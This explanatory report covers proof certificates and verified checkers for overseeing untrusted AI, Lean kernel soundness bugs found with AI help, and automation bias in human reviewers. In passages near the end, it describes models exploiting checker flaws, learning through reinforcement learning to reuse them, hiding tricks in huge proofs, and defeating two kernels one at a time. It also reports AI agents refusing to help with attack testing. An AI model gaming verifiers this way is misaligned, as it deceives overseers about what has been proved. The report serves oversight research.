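Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested the format on part of a computer proof about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof shows that nobody can colour all positive whole numbers red or blue without making all three numbers in some triple the same colour. The part they checked adds 68,667 clauses. Their Coq checker took 8 minutes 25 seconds, including about 15 seconds for an extra test. A second verified checker, written in ACL2 and optimised for speed, took under 9 seconds.

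The ACL2 check took only slightly longer than DRAT-trim's search and conversion, so the whole process took about twice as long as running DRAT-trim alone. With the check, the overseer no longer had to trust DRAT-trim.

In 2026, Philipp reported faster checking of LRAT proofs. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a new LRAT checker and a proof that it is correct. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, then checked that proof. The speed comparison used LRAT proofs of at least 10 megabytes, some as large as 4.6 gigabytes.

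| Existing LRAT checker | Verified? | Speed of the new checker |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-trim | No | About the same on one thread, 2.6 times as fast on eight |
| lrat-check | No | About 12 times as fast |
| cake_lpr | Yes, including its machine code | About 8 times as fast |

The timings are rough because the laptop was doing other work, and Philipp ran cake_lpr only on the 29 proofs of up to 150 megabytes. The new checker's guarantee is also weaker than cake_lpr's, because it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. Still, an overseer can now use a verified checker that is no slower than an unverified one. Hints also help with parallel checking, since threads can check different steps at the same time when each step lists the clauses it needs.

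The same approach works for solvers that handle arithmetic and other theories as well as true-or-false variables. Verus relies on one such solver, z3. Verus turns a program and its specification into questions, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. Philipp's agents modified z3 to write a certificate for each result. The table compares Verus's normal running time with the time needed to check the certificates and the final step of Verus's translation.

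| Programs under test | Questions | Verus with z3 | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set solvers | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| Checker for z3's certificates | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| Checker for LRAT proofs | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |

In total, checking took about as long as the original verification. But it took seven times as long for the first program, whose questions were easy for z3, and only 58% as long for the second, whose questions were hard. Certificates save the most time when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

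All 3,726 answers passed, but Philipp points out that the agents had designed the certificate format for this kind of code, so the figure doesn't predict coverage on other kinds of code. When z3 can't justify a step, it leaves a marked hole in the certificate, and the checker always rejects a hole that the proof depends on.

Coverage was slightly lower for clingo, a solver for problems stated as logical rules. The researchers ran it 16,015 times under 100 different sets of options. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the proof format didn't support the options, and in another 31 it produced no valid proof. Two independently written checkers accepted the proofs from the other 15,662 runs. In the 353 failed runs, about 2% of the total, the overseer got no certified answer but didn't accept a false one.

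### An untrusted step inside a compiler

Compiler designers used the same division of labour before language models existed. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Coq. It has to assign a program's variables to *registers*, the few very fast storage locations in a processor. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both at once.

Suppose a program needs the variables a and b at the same time, and later b and c, but never a and c. Two registers are enough, because a and c can share one. Finding a good assignment for thousands of variables is a hard graph-colouring problem, and the best practical methods are complicated. Checking an assignment is much simpler, because the checker only has to confirm that variables needed at the same time are in different places.

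*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) proves the correctness of a checker for register assignments and leaves the code that produces them unverified. If that untrusted code puts two variables in the same register when both values are still needed, the checker rejects the assignment and compilation stops. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extends the check to methods that move variables between registers and memory while the program runs.

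A valid assignment can still be inefficient. If the untrusted code keeps a frequently used variable in slow memory for no reason, the checker accepts the assignment, and the program gives the right results but takes longer every time it runs. The overseer would need a separate test for speed, because the checker tests only for correctness.

### Models that suggest invariants, lemmas and branches

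A model can also help a solver without writing a proof or a solution. Researchers have tested models that suggest a key fact about a program, choose which known theorems to use, or decide how to split a problem into cases.

**Loop invariants.** Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 units, with left = 100 and spent = 0. In a loop, it moves one unit at a time from left to spent until left = 0. An overseer wants to prove that spent = 100 at the end. A program verifier can do this if it has a suitable *loop invariant*, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass.

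The invariant "spent + left = 100" works because it is true at the start, each pass preserves it, and it implies that spent = 100 when left = 0. A model might also suggest "spent ≤ 50", which the verifier rejects because a pass can raise spent from 50 to 51, or "spent ≥ 0", which is always true but doesn't imply that spent ends at 100. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the verifier accept a false claim, provided the verifier tests the invariant instead of assuming it.

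*InvBench* (2025) compares language models with UAutomizer, a conventional verifier that finds its own invariants. It measures whether the invariants a model suggests are correct and how often they speed up verification. Claude Sonnet 4's suggestions gave a speedup on 8.8% of problems with one attempt and on 22.1% with the best of 16. Training Qwen3-Coder-480B on 3,589 examples raised the share of problems it sped up from 8% to 29.2%. Complete verifiers built around language models had no significant advantage over UAutomizer.

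These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The choice of measure still matters, because a correct invariant doesn't help if the ordinary verifier would have finished sooner without it. An overseer could limit the time lost to poor suggestions by running UAutomizer alongside the model, as in the log search.

**Lemma selection.** A theorem prover can use results that people have already proved, but it slows down if it has to consider too many. Lean's mathematical library contained more than 270,000 theorems in May 2026, according to de Moura. A *lemma selector* chooses a few that might help with the current goal.

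In *Magnushammer* (2023), Mikuła and colleagues trained a neural network to select premises for proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their system proved 59.5% of a set of problems taken from existing Isabelle proofs, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer, the standard tool. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) reports a smaller gain in Lean, where an automated prover solved 21% more goals with a trained selector than with existing selectors.

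Lemma selection prunes only the search for a proof, and the kernel still checks every step of any proof the prover finds. The prover may fail to prove a true theorem if the model omits an essential lemma, or run out of time if the model includes 50 irrelevant ones. The model must choose from theorems that already have proofs, because a lemma it invented would be an unproved assumption.

**Branching.** Suppose an overseer wants to prove that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign would make an image classifier misread it. Many classifiers contain units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the verifier's bounds are too loose to settle the question, it can split the problem into two cases, one where a particular unit's input is positive and one where it isn't, and get tighter bounds in each.

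The choice of unit can greatly affect the number of cases the verifier has to settle. Suppose splitting on unit A settles both cases, while splitting on any of ten other units doesn't help. If a good guide chooses A first, the verifier finishes after 2 cases. If a bad guide chooses the other ten first, the verifier has to split each of the resulting 1,024 cases on A, which makes 2,048. The conclusion is the same with either guide because the verifier settles every case, but with a time limit the verifier might not finish.

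Lu and Kumar (2020), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a network to choose these splits by imitating a thorough but slow selection method. On several image classifiers, the network roughly halved both the number of cases and the total time compared with the best hand-designed rule. When the network's choice barely improved the bounds, the verifier fell back on the hand-designed rule.

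### OpenAI's proofs from August and October 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least a decade. One solution showed that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question in group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten Lean proofs uses "sorry".

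Reports disagree about the cost. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also called *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gives it as less than $2,000 per result, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives roughly $2,000 for all ten. OpenAI's own page supports the second figure, giving roughly $2,000 as the price of all the tokens needed to find the solutions, or about $200 per result. This excludes the later work on manuscripts and Lean proofs. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't report how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

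OpenAI gave more information about failures when it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used the same amount on average, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each problem it solved or made progress on.

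About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. The code covers 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them it doesn't state the paper's main result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

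We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence by itself. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of being in that group. The two other withdrawals came from the same error, so they add little evidence. The way the kernel works is a stronger reason to trust the checked results.

Checking a proof can also take substantial computing resources. Anthropic used AI to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Xena describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory, and a later one that succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. A hostile model could exploit this by submitting proofs that are too long to check. The overseer can refuse any proof above a certain size, but may lose some true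 results.

OpenAI's figures measure how many results the model produced and how much computing it used. They don't measure how well Lean resists a model that is trying to get a false theorem accepted, because OpenAI only set the model to solve the problems.

Philipp tested resistance more directly, though on a small scale, by submitting five kinds of false LRAT proof for satisfiable formulas. One was empty, and another deleted clauses, then claimed a contradiction. The verified checker rejected all five. In a larger test, two LRAT checkers received about 3,200 inputs that they should have rejected, including corrupted hints, and neither accepted any. Philipp had first asked AI agents to invent their own attacks on the wider verification system, but the agents' safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. Philipp used a fixed list of attacks instead, which can't reveal weaknesses that nobody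 has thought of.

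## Failures found in proof checkers and formal statements

In 2026, people working with AI models found new *soundness bugs* in Lean's kernel, which are flaws that let it accept false proofs. One such bug is enough to undermine every result, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Even if the kernel is correct, an overseer can still be misled when the formal statement differs from what they meant.

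### How to check a proof from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

For an honest proof, it is usually enough to confirm that Lean accepts the theorem and to list the axioms it depends on. A malicious proof needs stronger checks, because code that runs during the build could insert a theorem the kernel never checked, or change how Lean interprets the statement. For these checks, the guide recommends a tool called *comparator*.

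1. The overseer writes the statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported proof through the kernel without running any of the submitted code.
4. It confirms that the proved statement matches the overseer's.

Rute (2025) had proposed the last step for cases where one party writes the statement and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. The overseer still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's code, the sandbox and the statement in the trusted file.

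### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, applying the rule repeatedly gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It didn't use "sorry", and the official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers posted a fix one hour later and released it that day.

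*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition. This was a programming mistake, not an error in Lean's logic. The front end, which turns ordinary source code into input for the kernel, does check that part, so an honest user was unlikely to run into the bug.

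Nanoda also checked the part that the official Lean kernel skipped, but the old version failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof combined the two bugs by putting something the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part the official kernel skipped.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. If the model did use the report, publishing a fix shows attackers how to target anyone who hasn't updated yet.

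The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Comparator alone would not have stopped the disproof, and advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* says that Kumar knowingly used the bug to publicise his company, not to pass the disproof off as real mathematics, and that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The case therefore shows that a false proof can pass two kernels, but it gives little evidence about whether one could also fool careful readers.

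### Further bugs in Lean's kernel

Six days before the Collatz fix, the Lean developers released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator replays proofs without running the submitted code, so this bug didn't affect it.

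The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness problems, including the two from July, and one fixes a possible soundness problem. The other six mostly add checks. One of the three newly listed soundness problems affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

Later in August, the developers fixed three more bugs that let users prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them using the company's internal models. The table compares them with the Collatz bug.

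| Kind of flaw in the official system | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Kernel skipped part of a nested definition (Collatz) | Only an outdated version, because of a separate bug |
| Stored results made a comparison depend on earlier comparisons | No |
| Kernel misclassified a malformed expression instead of rejecting it | Yes |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | No, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

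The overflow was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean programs run. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) says exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases. Bugs in the runtime or in outside libraries can therefore make a kernel give wrong results even if the kernel's own code is correct.

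It also limits the size of numbers in the kernel to 128 MB by default. Without a limit, a short proof could make the kernel do an enormous calculation, which would waste the overseer's time but wouldn't cause the kernel to accept anything false.

A search with Claude produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. Searches with OpenAI's models did find bugs in Lean's kernel, so the Claude result doesn't establish that the kernel was sound. The number of bugs a search finds depends on the model, the effort and where people tell the model to look, as well as on the checker.

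### Bugs outside the kernel

Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different results on extreme inputs. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Because one expression had two values, Lean could derive a contradiction, and it showed its usual signs of success for a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

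The kernel was working correctly. The proof depended on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust the compiled code, and an overseer who read the list of assumptions would have noticed it there. Comparator can't check proofs that depend on compiled code, so they can't pass the recommended check. The developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the mismatch itself within five days.

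Programs with correctness proofs can fail in similar ways. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports a test in which a Claude agent ran the program almost 106 million times on generated inputs. The agent had no access to the proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't assume the code was free of bugs.

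The article reports no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads archive files, about which nothing had been proved, crashed on a file wrongly labelled as enormous. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which sometimes reserved too little memory for the data it was about to read. The proofs assume the runtime works. The article compares this with a 2011 study of the CompCert compiler, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

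The specification can also leave out something the user wants. A program that returned each file unchanged, without compressing it, would satisfy the theorem about recovering the original.

### Statements that mean something else

Suppose an overseer wants proof that an agent never spends more than its budget of 100 units, and writes the rule as "100 − spent is never less than 0". If the overseer declares the amounts as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean calculates 100 − 150 as 0. The rule is then true however much the agent spends, so Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof of it even for an agent that spends 150. Writing the rule as "spent ≤ 100" avoids the problem.

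Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for errors like this in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their automatic checks covered 10,318 problems across 13 versions of these sets and produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of the findings, they had a machine-checked certificate of the defect, such as a counterexample. Many problems appear in several versions, so these totals don't give an error rate.

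| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, range across seven versions | 244–488 | 37–193 | 0–13 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Half of the certified defects (199, all in ProverBench) are unproved assumptions, which a prover might be able to cite instead of finding a proof. Most of the other findings are warnings about places where a formula might not mean what it seems to. For example, 1,518 warnings are about division, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. Many warnings are false alarms, since the author may have excluded zero in a way the checks didn't recognise.

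The automatic checks also miss many errors of meaning. One ProofNet exercise was about finite-dimensional spaces, but the Lean version didn't require the spaces to be finite-dimensional. An early CombiBench problem included a condition that nothing could satisfy, so its conclusion followed trivially.

Errors in formal statements can make an AI prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original exercises, and the provers' scores fell when people repaired those statements.

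A false statement reduces the overseer's coverage, because a sound kernel won't accept any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the model can prove it without establishing what the overseer wanted to know. This happened when an AI system called Aristotle found an easy proof of the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People noticed only afterwards that this version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

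The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. If an AI only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, it can replace a faulty step in the written proof with a different argument. The formal theorem is still proved, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse that argument or learn from it.

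They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. So no program can translate every text faithfully, but people can still check individual translations.

### Reading the statement and its definitions

Comparator can confirm that a proof matches the overseer's statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement is right. Checking the statement usually takes much less reading than checking the proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* gives an example from November 2026.

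The 2026 audit covers the Lean archive that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function and the distribution of prime numbers. One replay of the archive covered 175,187 modules, but the theorem can be stated in a short file using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

The archive contains a condition that is always true, and its name appears in ten statements and twelve proofs. Such a condition could make an intermediate result weaker than its name suggests. It can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel accepts that theorem only if it follows from what the earlier steps actually prove. An always-true condition would be a problem in the final statement, so the audit confirmed that this statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis. The audit did not check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function for errors.

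Many mathematicians use Mathlib's definitions, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. An overseer who wants to prove that an agent "never shares confidential data" has no such library and would need new definitions of "share" and "confidential", which fewer people would have tested.

AI models can help find mismatches between a formal statement and its description. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, checking each for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better. False alarms only waste time if people use the warnings to decide which statements to read first. Reading only the flagged statements is pruning, and it lets through the errors the model missed.

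These checks are still far from routine. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the usual criteria for an important Lean proof: a trusted statement, a clean build, confirmation that the proof proves exactly that statement, and a check with an independent kernel. In November 2026, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically applied such tests to OpenAI's 722 papers.

### Using several kernels

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. Its author, writing two days after the Collatz fix, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The article also objects that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel and use a lot of memory to store complete proofs. Robin Milner's older design doesn't need stored proofs, because it uses a programming language in which only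 the kernel's rules can create theorems.

The evidence from August is more favourable to independent kernels. Nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the stored-results bug, and the memory bug didn't affect it. But Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the misclassified expression. These were deliberate tests, so they don't show how often a second kernel would catch a false proof in ordinary use.

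Lean has since made such checks easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command also checks the proof with four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, and the new con-leche and con-ron.

Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a proof checker for Lean, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if a certain version of set theory is consistent. The checker gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel, so the extra safety adds little time. However, the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer.

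Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean and Rust are very unlikely to have the same compiler or runtime bug, so using both kernels gives strong protection. However, two kernels can fail without sharing a bug, as when the Collatz disproof passed two kernels by using a different bug in each. An attacker would still need to find both bugs and a way to combine them.

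*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that even with a perfect kernel, a Lean proof is only as good as Lean's logic, and that no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof therefore has to assume that a version of set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians would worry less about this assumption than about bugs in the software.

### Why many attempts favour a flaw

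Repeated attempts at a formal proof are harmless only if the checker has no flaws. Suppose the checker has a flaw, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting it. Someone who submits ten proofs will almost certainly never exploit it, but a model that makes a million attempts probably will.

The flaw matters more for hard problems. If 1% of attempts produce a valid proof, only about one accepted proof in 10,000 exploits the flaw. If only one attempt in ten million produces a valid proof, about ten out of every eleven accepted proofs exploit it. So an overseer should be most suspicious of accepted proofs for problems where a valid proof was least likely.

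Reinforcement learning can make this worse. A model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely in future. If the reward depends only on the checker's verdict, a model that finds a flaw by chance will learn to use it again. Exploiting a flaw that works for every statement would even score higher than honest proving, because it also earns rewards on problems that have no valid proof.

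For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make Lean report success without a proper kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that OpenAI's models also found some of their bugs by cheating during training. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes the three August bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests that people were looking for them.

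A second kernel helps less if the model can see each kernel's verdict separately. Suppose each kernel has an unrelated flaw that one attempt in a million exploits. Exploiting both at once by chance would take about a trillion attempts, but a model that sees separate verdicts can find the flaws one at a time in about two million, plus the work of combining them. An overseer could reduce this risk by keeping one kernel out of training and using it only for final checks, although a model with access to a computer could still download and study a public kernel.

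*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, posted in September 2026, describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year of the post. To count, the proof must pass comparator and remain unexposed for at least 48 hours while at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it. Max expects this to happen and argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks people will spot the cheating quickly. Comparator's exported file can't run code, so experts can safely inspect it in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel often looks wrong when inspected another way. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error when written as ordinary source code. Thomas is more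 worried about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

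## Trials in which the trusted checker is a person

A persuasive comment can sway a person who checks an AI's work, though not Lean's kernel. If a model has marked an agent's script "safe" before a reviewer opens it, the reviewer may approve it because of the mark. When that happens, the reviewer still makes every decision but no longer protects the overseer from the model's mistakes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this happens: people overlook problems that an automated system didn't flag, and they follow its wrong advice. Overlooking unflagged problems has much the same effect as pruning, because people check unflagged items less.

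### Mammograms with false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. Each scan came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

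The study doesn't report how the radiologists did without suggestions, so some of the 12 scans may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice, since the AI was simulated. The design is still relevant to untrusted models, because a hostile model could also give ten good suggestions before a bad one.

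### Accuracy with right help, wrong help and no help

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, measured unaided accuracy too. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students, who chose between a normal ear, an acute infection, and fluid without an acute infection. The participants then judged the same photographs again with suggestions presented as an AI's, which one of the researchers had made up. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for 3.

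Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but this average hides a loss. On the 18 photographs with right suggestions, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. On the other 3, it fell from 41% to 25%. Participants who had first diagnosed one of these 3 correctly switched to a wrong diagnosis in 174 of 322 cases, or 54%. Their average confidence on these photographs didn't change, so it gave no warning. (No group judged the photographs twice without the AI, so a second look may explain some of the changes.)

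The 83% roughly corresponds to consistency and the 25% to robustness. But the 25% comes from three errors that a researcher chose, and a hostile model might find worse ones, whereas the theorems on searching a log limit the damage from every possible guess.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's help cause the problem (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They paid people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts or arrangements of this output, and a tenth worked without it. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the second AI was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly.

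People who saw the search results and quotations did better than the unaided group when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies about 45% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. They relied too much on the AI even though the screen warned them that it could be mistaken, and offering a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce this over-reliance.

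Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case had one version with a correct AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version, so differences in difficulty between cases can't explain the results. There were only ten residents at each level of training.

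| Study and group | AI right: alone → with help | AI wrong: alone → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues, all participants | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations only | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | not reported → 79.7% | not reported → 19.8% |
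| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | not reported → 82.3% | not reported → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | not reported → 77.3% | not reported → 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | not reported → 90.7% | not reported → 89.3% |

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not reliably. The advanced residents did about equally well with right and wrong estimates. In the eardrum study, however, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of physicians with at least 11 years of experience from 56% to 36%.

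Training people to use AI critically may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The group offered unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while the group whose advice had errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the score on the altered ones was about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT.

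The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. A plain answer raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time after a plain answer, 30% after step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% after a list.

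Some of the benefit of reasoning came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. Among cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, reasoning had no significant effect. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Explanations didn't help, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident. Such misjudgments are a problem for formal verification too, since people have to judge the formal statements.

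Other studies found less automation bias. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that looked no different from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong one.

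People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public and people at the US military academy at West Point identified something themselves and then saw advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. The rate of such switches was 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for the West Point group.

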